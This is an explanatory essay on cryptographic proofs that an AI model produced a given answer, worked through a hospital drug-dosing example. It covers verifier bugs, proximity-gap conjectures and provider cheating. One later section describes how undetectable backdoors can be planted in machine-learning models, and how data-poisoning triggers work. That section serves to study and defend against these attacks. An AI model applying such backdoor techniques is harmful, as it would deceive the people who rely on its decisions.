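The prover can avoid the problem by repairing the multipliers before the proof. Raising 1.999 to 2 makes the certificate exact again. *Matching in Random-Order Streams via Historical Deletion Bounds* (2026) does this on a much larger scale. Its multipliers came from a numerical search, and after they were rounded to fractions, some conditions failed by a tiny amount. A small adjustment fixed them, and a checker confirmed all 996,325 inequalities in exact arithmetic. Repaired multipliers may give a slightly higher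 upper limit than the best multipliers would. The certificate then proves that the plan is within a known small distance of the optimum.

Precision doesn't help if the firm enters the wrong objective. Suppose the second route really earns 20 per tonne, but someone typed 2. The certified plan (3, 1) then earns 29, while (0, 2), the plan from the crude rule that favors y, earns 40. The certificate for (3, 1) is still valid because it is about the earnings the firm entered.

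## How a false claim could still be accepted

The soundness error limits how often a verifier accepts a false claim only if the hash function behaves as the security proof assumes, the parameters are large enough, the equations describe the procedure, and the verifier program makes every check. A fault in any of these could let the dosing company get a proof of 60 mg accepted when its model yields 40 mg.

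### When a program can compute the hash function

The Fiat–Shamir transform uses a hash function to generate the verifier's challenges. To show that this is safe, cryptographers replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random answer for each new input and the same answer whenever that input is repeated. Nobody can learn an answer without querying the oracle, so a dishonest prover can do little except try one false proof after another and hope for a lucky challenge.

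A real hash function is a short public program, unlike the random oracle that replaces it in the security proof. Arnon and Yogev (2025) explain in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* why this difference matters. The proof fixes the protocol before introducing the oracle, so the program being proved cannot use the oracle's answers. A program can use a real hash function's outputs because it can compute the hash itself.

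Theorists had long built artificial schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed the same weakness in arguments based on GKR, which some blockchain networks rely on. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), for every choice of hash function they construct a circuit about which the argument accepts a false statement. Switching to a stronger hash function therefore does not help. Interactive GKR is unaffected because its challenges come from the verifier.

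The forger needs a circuit built around the hash function in use. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) called such situations "still highly contrived". A dosing model designed for medical reasons contains no such circuit, and the 2025 result gives no way to forge a proof about it. But the result also rules out a security proof covering every program, so the safety of ordinary programs remains an assumption. The hospital can reduce the risk by taking the definition of F from someone other than the company, or by having an expert read it.

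One proposed repair is to allow only circuits too simple to compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev call this "highly impractical", because designers make hash functions small and fast, while proof systems have to handle very large programs. The restriction would also interfere with recursion, where the circuit has to recompute the hashes of the inner proof.

Arnon and Yogev propose adding a puzzle instead. The prover hashes its message to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the message together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the whole circuit can do, so the circuit can't work out its own challenge, while the verifier only has to check the solution. They prove this defeats the known type of attack in a model where the circuit can also consult the oracle, but the proof covers only protocols with three messages, and GKR has many more.

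### How many attempts an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ allows

Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable in the random-oracle model. A forger who tries false proofs in private would need about 2¹⁰³ (10³¹) hash evaluations for a good chance of success. At the price Thaler cites, $45,000 for nearly 2⁶⁴ evaluations, this would cost about $25 quadrillion, roughly 200 times the world's annual economic output. A forger with $3 billion could afford about 2⁸⁰ evaluations and would have about a one in 8 million chance of success.

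Thirty of the 103 bits of security come from the proof-of-work puzzle, which the prover must solve before it learns which positions the verifier will check. Without the puzzle, that step might have only 73 bits, and a forgery could cost as little as $23 million.

### Proven and conjectured bounds

In a hash-based proof, the verifier catches false data by checking random positions, and the number of checks needed depends on how closely an invalid row can resemble a valid one. In the Ligero example, the company extended each row of two numbers to eight values on a line. Two points determine a line, so any eight numbers agree with some line in at least two places. This share, two in eight, is called the rate of the code. Codes built this way from lines or higher-degree polynomials are called Reed–Solomon codes.

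To save work, the verifier checks a combination of rows, such as f + αg, where it picks α at random. Errors in the rows can cancel. If f is too large by 2 in some column and g is too small by 1 there, the combination is correct in that column when α = 2. The security proof needs a theorem, called a proximity gap, that such cancellations rarely make bad rows look valid.

The classical theorems apply as long as the fraction of columns where bad rows agree with valid ones is no more than about the square root of the rate, or half the columns at a rate of 1/4. Each random check then misses the problem with probability 1/2, so reaching an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes 100 checks. Many designers relied on a stronger conjecture, which lowers the limit almost to the rate itself. Each check would then miss with probability 1/4, so 50 checks would be enough and the proof would be about half as large.

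In November 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved three versions of this conjecture, which designers had used for FRI and its successors. The same month, *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (Diamond and Gruen, 2025) disproved one of them for codes whose rate shrinks towards zero. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) gives a counterexample for a family of codes over prime fields. All of these failures occur close to the conjectured limit.

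According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, moving a system to the nearest settings that nobody has disproved makes its proofs 2–3% larger. Moving to proven settings roughly doubles both proof size and verification time. The prover's time hardly changes in either case.

Systems that keep their old settings may be weaker than they appear. Kadianakis (2025), writing for the Ethereum Foundation in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, warns that a proof "advertised as 100 bits might actually be 80". At the price above, that would lower the cost of a forgery from about $3 quadrillion to $3 billion. Nobody would spend that much to change one patient's dose, but Ethereum's blockchain holds hundreds of billions of dollars. The foundation therefore asked developers to reach 100 bits under proven bounds by May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of that year.

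The proven range then grew in September 2026. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues solved the closely related problem of finding every valid row near a given one, for fields of large characteristic (such as those built on a large prime). In *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, Jeronimo (2026) extended their method to prove a proximity gap over prime fields at any fixed distance from the limit. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) report in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* that both proofs were found "with AI assistance". The proofs don't contradict the counterexamples, because in those the distance from the limit shrinks as the code gets longer.

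Designers can't yet use Jeronimo's theorem to choose parameters. Under the theorem, at most n^C values of α are bad for a row of n entries, but the exponent C depends on the distance from the limit and may be large. If C were 10, the bound for a row of 2²⁰ entries would be 2²⁰⁰, far more than the number of elements in a 128-bit field. The theorem also doesn't cover binary fields, which some fast systems use. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that rules out a general bound of this form for binary fields.

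Long rows reduce security even within the classical range, where the known bound on the probability of a bad α is about n/q for a row of n entries and a field of q elements. Chiesa and colleagues estimate that the factor n often removes 20 to 30 bits of security. They propose replacing α with α + βx, where α and β are random and x is the position in the row. For a row of 2²⁰ entries and a 128-bit field, this lowers the bound from 2⁻¹⁰⁸ to about 2⁻¹²².

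Chiesa and colleagues stress that this figure covers only one part of a system. The full calculation must also include repeated folding, the random position checks, the commitments and the Fiat–Shamir transform. When a supplier quotes a security level, the hospital should ask whether it covers the whole proof and whether it relies on a conjecture. Sable's figure uses proven proximity bounds, so the disproved conjectures do not affect it.

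### Missing equations and faulty verifiers

A sound protocol proves that the equations its developers wrote are satisfied, even if those equations are wrong. The usual error is a missing constraint, which allows a witness that the real procedure would never produce.

The shop's program from the earlier example recommends an item only if 3a + 2b is at least 10. For a = 2 and b = 1, 3a + 2b − 10 is −2, which is 95 modulo 97, and four binary digits can represent only the numbers 0 to 15. Suppose the developer forgets the equation that forces t₀ to be 0 or 1. A dishonest prover can then set t₀ to 95 and the other digits to 0. All the remaining equations hold, so the verifier accepts the false claim that the program recommended the item.

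Ordinary tests would not reveal this mistake, because an honest prover always supplies real binary digits, and its proofs pass with or without the missing equation. Testers have to create false witnesses and confirm that the verifier rejects them. A mathematical proof can cover every witness. Solberg proves on paper that each building block of Sable's equations allows exactly one output for given inputs. This theorem would be false if a missing constraint let the prover choose between two outputs.

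Equations can also be too strict, so that an honest prover can't prove a true claim. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes such a case. SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, proves the execution of programs compiled for RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions. One RISC-V instruction adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 left out the step that sets the digit to zero. If the sum was odd, the prover crashed, and even if it had produced a proof, the verifier would have rejected it.

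SP1 passed 62 of 64 tests in a standard suite. One failure exposed this mistake, and the other was for an instruction SP1 had never supported. Succinct fixed the bug after Gunton's team reported it. The bug did not cause false claims to be accepted, but someone could have used it to stop a service from producing proofs.

The verifier program can also contain errors. It may derive a challenge from incomplete data, skip a comparison, or accept a number outside the permitted range. In one verifier for KZG commitments, the last challenge, which combines several checks into one, did not depend on the proofs it was supposed to combine. Auditors showed that a dishonest prover could use this to forge a proof for any public input, and the developers fixed the bug.

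*VRMaaS* (2026) describes a system for proving the scores that a model gives to other models' answers. Before drawing each challenge, the system should hash data including the public statement, every commitment, every earlier message from the prover, and identifiers for the request, the verifier and the configuration. It hashes them in a fixed order and labels each kind of data, which stops a prover from presenting one kind as another.

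A proof system can be unsound even when each of its parts is correct. Modern systems split a long computation into segments, prove them separately and combine the results by recursion (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026, *zkEVM Security Sprint*). If nothing forces the second segment to start from the memory contents that the first one left, both proofs can be valid even though no single run of the program matches them. The Ethereum Foundation therefore asks developers for a written argument that covers the whole system.

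### What a machine-checked proof covers

Formal verification can rule out many of these mistakes. Users write the claim and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The result applies only to what the theorem describes. FlashProve's Lean theorems show that its protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge, but according to Solberg, the developers tested the C++ and CUDA programs that carry it out rather than formally verifying them.

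A bug in the prover's code can't by itself make a false claim pass, because the verifier doesn't rely on that code. The hospital therefore mainly needs assurance that the verifier and the equations are correct. If it runs a C++ verifier that nobody has connected to the Lean theorems, its confidence in an "accept" still depends on testing.

In October 2025, Succinct and the security company Nethermind announced that they had verified SP1's equations for 62 processor instructions in Lean. In a typical theorem, if a row of values satisfies the equations for one instruction and matches the machine's state before that instruction, then the state afterwards is what the official RISC-V specification requires. Gunton and colleagues at the Ethereum Foundation examined the theorems and found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions.

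| Instructions | Announced | Complete, correct proofs | Problems with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem with contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps and branches | 10 | 7 | Two without a theorem, one that excludes valid inputs |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six unfinished proofs, four of which also use the wrong specification; one without a theorem |

Because of a copying error, the contradictory theorem assumed that the same value was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the conclusion without any evidence about the equations. The equations turned out to be correct, and a valid proof was easy once the extra assumption was removed. The four proofs with the wrong specification used the rule for loading one byte to check instructions that load two or four.

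The kernel could not flag either mistake, because it checks only whether a proof establishes its statement. An AI agent helped find them when Alex Hicks had it list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether each was reasonable under the RISC-V standard.

The proofs did not catch the jump bug for a similar reason. The theorem for that instruction assumed that the sum was a multiple of 4, so it did not cover the odd sums that crashed the prover. The theorem was also about soundness, and the bug affected completeness.

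The proofs also depend on four axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Two state that certain memory checks always succeed. Gunton considers this true, but it had to be assumed because the calculation exceeded Lean's limits. A third states that a channel to the host computer is off.

The remaining axiom is that SP1's memory-protection mode is off. If the mode is on, the equations no longer force every executed instruction to match the loaded program. The mode appears as a public value in the proof, so anyone who relies on these theorems has to check that this value is zero. The theorems also cover only one instruction at a time. According to Succinct's announcement, the verification did not cover the equations that connect instructions and keep memory consistent.

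ArkLib, a Lean library from an Ethereum Foundation project, is meant to supply the protocol side of such proofs. According to Lean's *ArkLib*, it contains formal versions of the sum-check protocol, polynomial commitments, FRI and the Fiat–Shamir transform, which other developers can reuse. Many working provers are written in Rust, so developers have to translate the code into Lean with tools such as Aeneas or Hax and then prove that it matches ArkLib's definitions. An error in the translation could leave them with a correct proof about a different program.

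Even a careful formal proof may not cover everything the running system does. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* analyzes interactive GKR but not Fiat–Shamir, which the running system uses. It proves that a challenge is uniformly random if its four components are, but not that the software's hashes produce uniformly random components.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

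The hospital can accept a false claim even when the verifier program works perfectly. Suppose the company sends a proof file that contains the commitment, the patient's measurements, the reply and the proof. If the hospital's software reads all of these from the file, the check shows only that the file is consistent. The company could have taken the file from another patient's request or used a model that nobody has examined.

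The hospital should build the statement itself from the measurements and random string it sent, the reply it received, and a commitment from a registry that the company cannot edit undetected. It should then use the verifier to check the proof against that statement. It should not rely on a green tick on the company's website, because the company controls what the page displays.

The hospital should treat the verifier's constants the same way it treats the commitment. These constants include the digest of the lookup tables and, for Groth16 or KZG, the public parameters from the trusted setup.

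### Before relying on an "accept"

A hospital can do the first four of these checks itself and will probably need a specialist for the rest.

1. Get the verifier's source code from a public release, build it, and run it on your own machine. Record the version.
2. Build the statement from your own records and compare the weight commitment with the dated registry entry.
3. Test the verifier with false claims. Change the dose in the reply, alter one measurement, swap in another model's commitment, and submit last week's proof for today's patient. It should reject all four.
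4. Compare the cost of a forgery with what someone could gain from it. A proof that protects thousands of decisions needs a larger margin than a proof of one dose.
5. Ask for the security level of the whole system in bits, how many of those bits come from a puzzle, and which conjectures the figure depends on.
6. Find out who wrote the program that the proof covers, and whether an outsider has read it.
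7. Ask whether auditors tried to satisfy the equations with false witnesses, and whether they examined the version now in use.
8. If the supplier advertises formal verification, ask for the list of theorems, with their assumptions, axioms and unfinished parts. Gunton found that the SP1 proofs did not record which version of SP1 they described.

The hospital should keep each proof with its statement and the version of the verifier that accepted it. If someone later finds a bug in the verifier, a corrected version can check the old proofs again. A missing equation is harder to fix because the company has to produce new proofs. It can do that only if it still has the weights and the inputs.

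## What a valid proof does and does not say about the quality of the recommendation

If the hospital has made all these checks and the proof is sound, it knows that version 3 of the company's model outputs 40 mg for the measurements the hospital sent. Whether 40 mg is a good dose for this patient depends on facts the proof does not cover.

The quality of a recommendation is its value under the user's real objective, compared with the best option available. If U(a) is what option a is really worth to the user, a recommendation y falls short of the best by

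max U(a) − U(y)

where the maximum covers every option the user could have taken. The crude delivery plan worth 4, for example, fell short by 7, because a plan worth 11 was possible. The statement behind a proof of provenance, y = F(W, x, r), contains neither U nor the list of options, so a verifier can't work out the shortfall from it.

### What a good recommendation depends on

A user can rely on a recommendation if the inputs are true, the procedure targets the user's real objective and performs well on it, and the provider followed the procedure. A proof of provenance covers only whether the provider followed the procedure.

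A typing error is enough to make the inputs false. Doctors often estimate how fast a man's kidneys clear a drug from the blood as (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), where creatinine is a waste product measured in blood samples. For a 70-year-old who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4, the formula gives 50 millilitres per minute. If a nurse types 0.7 instead, it gives 100, and a model that sets the dose in proportion to clearance recommends 40 mg when the patient should get 20. The proof is still valid because the hospital put 0.7 into the statement being proved. If the laboratory digitally signed its results and the software accepted only results with a valid signature, the typing error would be caught, but a blood sample labelled with another patient's name would not.

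The objective can be wrong even if every number is correct. Suppose the hospital wants patients to spend as few days there as possible, but the company's program ranks treatments by the length of the first stay. Treatment A takes 4 days, but 20% of patients come back for another 10, so the average total is 6 days. Treatment B takes 5 days, and only 2% come back for another 10, so the average total is 5.2 days. The program recommends A, and the company can prove that the program did so, even though B would save the average patient 0.8 days in hospital.

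A procedure can also pursue the right objective badly. The company could commit to a program that ignores the measurements and recommends 40 mg to everyone, and all its proofs would be valid. If the program is secret, a single proof doesn't help the hospital distinguish it from a careful model. Language models raise a related problem because their own outputs partly determine how much they reason. Song excludes cases where the model itself cuts its reasoning short from FlashProve-Next's guarantee. If version 3 outputs a guess after two lines of working, the guess still came from version 3.

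A missing proof doesn't show that a recommendation is bad, either. If the company quietly moves the hospital to a better version 4, the hospital gets better doses but no valid proof that they came from version 3.

### Conviction without an explanation

Some proofs also show why a claim is true. Anyone who multiplies 83 by 97 sees why 8051 is not prime. The dual certificate for the delivery plan, (2, 0, 1), shows the haulage firm that truck space and demand limit its earnings, but fuel does not.

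A zero-knowledge proof is designed to show the verifier only that the statement is true, and the statement doesn't mention quality. A doctor who saw a worked calculation with a clearance of 100 might think that rather high for a man of 70 and have the blood test repeated, but couldn't learn anything like that from the proof, which is 19 megabytes of numbers in a finite field.

If a language model gives reasons for its recommendation, a proof that covers the whole reply also shows that the model wrote them. The reasons may still be wrong, or may have had little to do with how the model arrived at 40 mg.

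### Carrying test results over to new answers

Proof that a recommendation came from a particular model is much more useful if someone has already measured how good the model is. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the provider publishes its model's test results with proofs and a hash of the weights. The provider can later prove that a new answer came from weights with the same hash, so the published results apply to the model that produced it.

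Suppose version 3 chose the right dose in 95% of test cases. The company also has a cheaper model that is right in 70% of cases, and it secretly uses that model for 40% of requests, picked at random. The hospital gets the right dose in

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%

of cases, so it sees three times as many errors as the test led it to expect. If the company has to prove that every answer came from version 3, accuracy returns to 95%.

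South and colleagues point out that providers have a reason to make such substitutions, because better models may cost more to run. Song lists other ways to save money, such as skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, lowering the reasoning budget and reusing the answer to a similar request. Anthropic adds that the quality of an output doesn't reliably show which model produced it.

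The hospital could try to detect the substitution by counting errors. If it eventually learns the right dose for 100 patients, it should find about 15 mistakes instead of 5, and would probably notice. But if the company uses the cheap model for only 4% of requests, accuracy drops from 95% to 94%. The hospital would then need to know the right dose for about 4,400 patients to have a 90% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a proof for every reply, the hospital would notice the first substituted answer.

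A test estimates how often F gives the right answer when the patient is drawn at random from some population and the seed is random. If a new patient comes from the same population and the new seed is also random, F's output has the same chance of being right. The proof shows that the answer is F's output, so the test result applies to it. The test's uncertainty applies too. If the 95% comes from 190 right answers out of 200, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 91% to 97%.

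### The same model with the same settings

The proof has to cover the whole procedure that produced the test results, because the same weights can perform very differently in different software. Ansari notes that developers increasingly improve a model's performance after training by sampling it repeatedly, letting it reason for longer or connecting it to tools.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If it answers each question five times and a program takes the majority answer, the result is correct 94% of the time. A company could advertise the 94%, serve single answers instead, and still prove that each came from the tested weights. To rule this out, the definition of F must include the vote, and the proof must cover all five answers.

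Number formats matter in the same way. Sable's proofs cover only the whole-number version of a model, so Solberg argues that a provider has to report that version's accuracy. The original model's test results don't apply to proved answers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system that proves selected parts of a run, makes a similar distinction. A proof that the reference version of a model yields a reply is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place.

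### Cases like those in the test

An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of the test patients were adults, for whom version 3 was right 97% of the time, and 10% were children, for whom it was right 77% of the time. Overall accuracy would be 95%. A children's hospital that relied on that figure would get the wrong dose for almost one patient in four, even though every proof was valid. South and colleagues mention a real example from facial recognition, where systems with good overall accuracy did much better on white and male faces than on others.

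For the same reason, 95% isn't necessarily the chance that a particular patient's dose is right. The doctor knows whether the patient is a child, and may know other ways the patient differs from those in the test. The accuracy for similar patients is then the better guide, if anyone has measured it.

Test cases can also be unrepresentative because they were in the model's training data. If the model memorized the answers, its score will be higher than its accuracy on new patients.

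### Choosing among valid runs

The transfer also fails if someone picks the seed after seeing what it produces. Suppose a drug manufacturer pays the company to favor high doses, and the company may run version 3 as often as it likes and show the hospital any of the results. If each run has an independent 5% chance of giving a wrong dose, the chance that at least one of 20 runs is wrong is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

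For 64% of patients, the company therefore has a wrong dose available to show. Its proof is valid because version 3 does give that dose with that seed. The test result is also still correct, since version 3 is right in 95% of its runs, but the run the hospital sees isn't chosen at random.

The 64% figure holds only if all patients are equally difficult and errors depend only on the seed. In practice, a model tends to make its mistakes on the same hard cases. If it always gets the same 5% of patients wrong and no others, extra runs don't give the company any more wrong doses to choose from. In an intermediate case, the error rate per run might be 1% for nine patients in ten and 41% for the tenth, which again averages 5%. With 20 runs, a wrong dose is then available for about 26% of patients.

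The computing a proof requires does little to discourage a company from making many runs and choosing which answer to show, because it only has to prove that answer. A Sable proof takes more than 40 times as long as a run, so 20 runs and one proof take only about 40% more computing than one run and one proof.

Running a model many times can be legitimate, since the most common of 20 doses may well be more accurate than the dose from a single run. But the rule for choosing the dose then has to be part of F, so that the proof covers all 20 runs and the choice among them. Such a proof takes about 20 times as much computation.

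Preventing selection requires that the company have no choices left once it can see an answer. The hospital fixes the input and contributes the random string from which the seed is derived, and it counts refusals, as Solberg suggests. Greedy decoding makes the seed irrelevant, but the company can still try 20 wordings of the system prompt if it controls the prompt, or try every version of its model if it has registered 20. The hospital's contract should therefore name the model version before the first request.

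These measures protect the hospital from the company, but they don't protect a regulator from the hospital. A doctor who wants to prescribe 60 mg can send the same request 20 times, each with a new random string, and file only the proof that supports the higher dose. The regulator needs a record of every run, such as a log with numbered entries that nobody can delete or change. The company logs each request before computing the answer, with one run per entry, and the proof refers to the entry's number. The regulator can then see the other 19 requests. If an entry could cover several runs and the company could decide later which of them counted, the log wouldn't reveal the discarded runs.

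If the weights are public, anyone who knows the seed can look for irregularities without a proof. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method that replays a run with the same random numbers and detects even subtle misconfigurations. The paper recommends that providers adopt standard sampling algorithms so that any outside party can run this check.

### Flaws that inspection may not find

Suppose an auditor also receives version 3's weights, tests them, studies them and computes the commitment. The model could still contain a flaw that someone planted on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that this is possible under standard cryptographic assumptions. (Shafi Goldwasser is also one of the inventors of the GKR protocol.)

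In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly altering the input. An applicant might ask for 20,013 instead of 20,000 and get the loan. The company could sell this as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's tests don't reveal the backdoor, because practically no ordinary application has the right digits.

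Goldwasser and colleagues construct such backdoors in two ways. One works for any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether the least significant digits of an application form a valid signature, and changes its decision if they do. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can't feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who reads the model's code might notice the signature check.

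The backdoor in the other construction can stay hidden even under full inspection. This construction applies to random Fourier features, a training method that draws many random numbers and then fits a simple model on top of them. The company runs exactly the training algorithm the bank asked for, on the bank's own data, and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector who has the finished model, the data and the random numbers still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor, unless the inspector can solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, but not for large language models, so their work doesn't show that inspecting a large language model is hopeless. Still, an auditor can't in general treat a clean inspection as proof that a model has no backdoor.

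This limits what a proof of provenance can do for the bank. The test results still apply to ordinary applicants, but not to an applicant who has bought the right digits, because that application is unlike those in the test. Even for that applicant, the bank would receive a valid proof that its committed model approved the loan.

A proof of training, such as the one Kaizen produces, is also not enough if the trainer picks the random numbers, because the trainer in this construction follows every step of the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. They add that these measures only help a customer who can specify the training algorithm. They leave open the case of a bank that hires the company for its expertise and so lets it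 make many other decisions too.

Trying to remove a backdoor without finding it has limits too. The bank could train the model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature backdoors can survive this. It could also add random noise to every application before the model reads it, which disrupts the hidden digits. But to choose how much noise to add, the bank has to know how much an attacker might change, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan for it.

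Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that one common kind of attack can't produce such well-protected backdoors. In a poisoning attack, the attacker only adds examples to the training data, some with the trigger and a malicious response and others without the trigger. The model learns the trigger from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the model.

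Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easily learned secret trigger, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as the number of examples grew. With a trigger based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The result doesn't affect Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, which plant the backdoor through the random numbers or by changing the model directly. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which usually come from deliberate attack exercises or from investigating an incident, so there may be none if nobody has yet used or found a backdoor.

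The hospital also has to ask who trained version 3, on what data, and who could have tampered with it, because a proof about the 40 mg dose contains no evidence on these points.

### A basis for audits or a misleading seal?

Supporters of provable inference think other safeguards can build on provenance. Constantin reports that Anthropic expects it to help evaluators, customers of services that route requests between models, and regulators. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that developers could also use it to protect their models against insiders and against tampering after release. South and colleagues suggest that a provider could deliver the answer at once and the proof later. They consider this especially relevant where a model's performance must remain auditable over time, such as when doctors use models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

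Provenance is also useful after something goes wrong. Suppose a patient is harmed by a 40 mg dose and the hospital has kept the proof. Investigators can establish which model recommended the dose and which measurements it used. If the creatinine level is 0.7 in the statement but 1.4 in the laboratory's record, the hospital is at fault. If the measurements are right, investigators can look into the model and whoever approved it. The company can't claim that the reply was forged or came from an outdated version.

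Proofs of individual answers are not enough for regulators, because a provider could prove every reply it gives the regulator while running an unapproved model for customers who never ask for a proof. To show that its chips ran only approved models, the provider would have to account for all their computing time. Ansari considers providers that lie about which model they run, and finds that no mechanism in the survey is adequate against a state that has advanced capabilities and runs the models itself.

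The main worry about proofs of provenance is that people will mistake them for endorsements. For years, web browsers showed a padlock next to the address of any site with an encrypted connection, and many people took it to mean that the site was trustworthy, even though fraudulent sites can encrypt their connections too. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome in 2023 because so many people misunderstood it. People could easily make the same mistake if they saw a green tick and the words "cryptographically verified" beside a recommended dose.

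Whether such a seal does more good than harm depends on how often providers cheat and how people react to the seal. Suppose the hospital's doctors normally catch 60% of wrong doses, but only 20% once they see a seal. If the company was honest all along, 5% of doses are wrong with or without the seal, and the seal doubles the share of patients who get a wrong dose, from 2% to 4%. If the company was using its cheap model for 40% of requests, 15% of doses were wrong before the seal and 6% of patients got one. The seal forces the company to go back to version 3, and the share falls to 4%. With these numbers, the seal helps only if the company was using the cheap model for more than 20% of requests.

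The seal would do harm only if it made doctors less careful, so its wording matters. The hospital's software could display "Version 3, registered in January, gives this dose for these measurements" and, beside it, the accuracy that evaluators measured for patients of the same age. If nobody has tested the model on such patients, the software should display that.

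## Adding a proof of quality to the proof of provenance

A provider can prove that the accuracy figure the hospital's software displays beside a dose is correct. It can also prove that a secret model treats similar people alike, or that a model is nearly the best of its kind. For some tasks, a model can produce a proof that each answer is correct, and then it doesn't matter which model produced the answer.

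### Proving a test score

In South and colleagues' method, the provider proves how accurate a secret model is by running it on every test case and making a proof of provenance for each answer. All the proofs contain the same hash of the weights. Anyone who has the correct answers can check the proofs and count how many of the model's answers are right.

Publishing every answer lets outsiders calculate other figures, such as how often the model is right for children, but a competitor could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. The provider can avoid this by hiding the answers and publishing one more proof, which shows that the individual proofs are valid and that the hidden answers give the stated score. The hospital then learns that the model is right in 95% of cases but not how often it is right for children, so it should ask the provider to include that figure in the claim.

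In South and colleagues' tests, a proof took 0.3 seconds for a network with 3,600 parameters and 46 minutes for one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters. FlashProve makes such tests affordable even for a very large model, at least if the answers are short. It takes 9.2 seconds of GPU time per request, so proving the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions takes about two and a half hours and costs roughly $8 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour.

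*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes another option, running the test inside trusted hardware so that the chip's signed report also covers the test conditions and the result. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares the options and recommends full proofs for audits on demand, where the parties want to rely on cryptography alone and keep evidence that others can check later. It recommends proving only a sample of requests when they arrive continuously.

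### Choosing the test after the commitment

A proved score can still be misleading. South and colleagues warn that a provider could train a model to do well on a particular benchmark and then serve that same model to everyone. In the extreme case, the company stores the right doses for 200 published test patients in its model and recommends 40 mg to everybody else. The model scores 100% with valid proofs.

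The company can't do this if it has to commit to its weights before it sees the test. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, build a protocol for language models around that order:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which values are acceptable.
2. The company fixes the equations for the model and the measurement, and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the company.
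4. The company runs the committed model on them and proves the resulting value.

The usual measurement is the loss, which is low if the model gives a high probability to each token that comes next. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99 per token, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 27% to 37%. The same training raised the loss on the model's original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63, so an auditor who tested only biomedical text would have missed the damage.

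The auditor can choose other measurements without changing the rest of the proof. The difference in loss between two sets of texts can show that a model serves one group worse than another. An unusually low loss on a single private document suggests that the model memorized it during training.

Liang and colleagues report that a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results, so a complete proof could take longer. The company also has to commit to the model's weights once, which takes two to three and a half minutes for one of the smaller models.

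Replaying the training would take far longer. Kaizen, which proves gradient descent step by step, needs about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, so 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Liang and colleagues' proof takes the same time however long the training lasted. But it gives no evidence about how the company trained the model or on what data, even though the "PoT" in its name, zkLLMPoT, stands for "proof of training".

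The hospital still has to trust the auditor to pick representative cases and not to leak them to the company in advance. The company sees the cases during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version. The company could also register many versions and advertise the one with the highest score, which may have been lucky. If it has 50 versions that are each right 95% of the time, and the auditor tests each on 200 new cases, the highest score will probably be about 98%. The auditor can correct for this by publishing every result or by retesting the top-scoring version on new cases.

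### Proving that similar people get the same decision

Some properties can't be measured by running a model on a list of cases, because they concern every input in some range. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lets a bank give each customer a certificate that its secret model would have made the same decision about anyone similar, whatever their sex or race.

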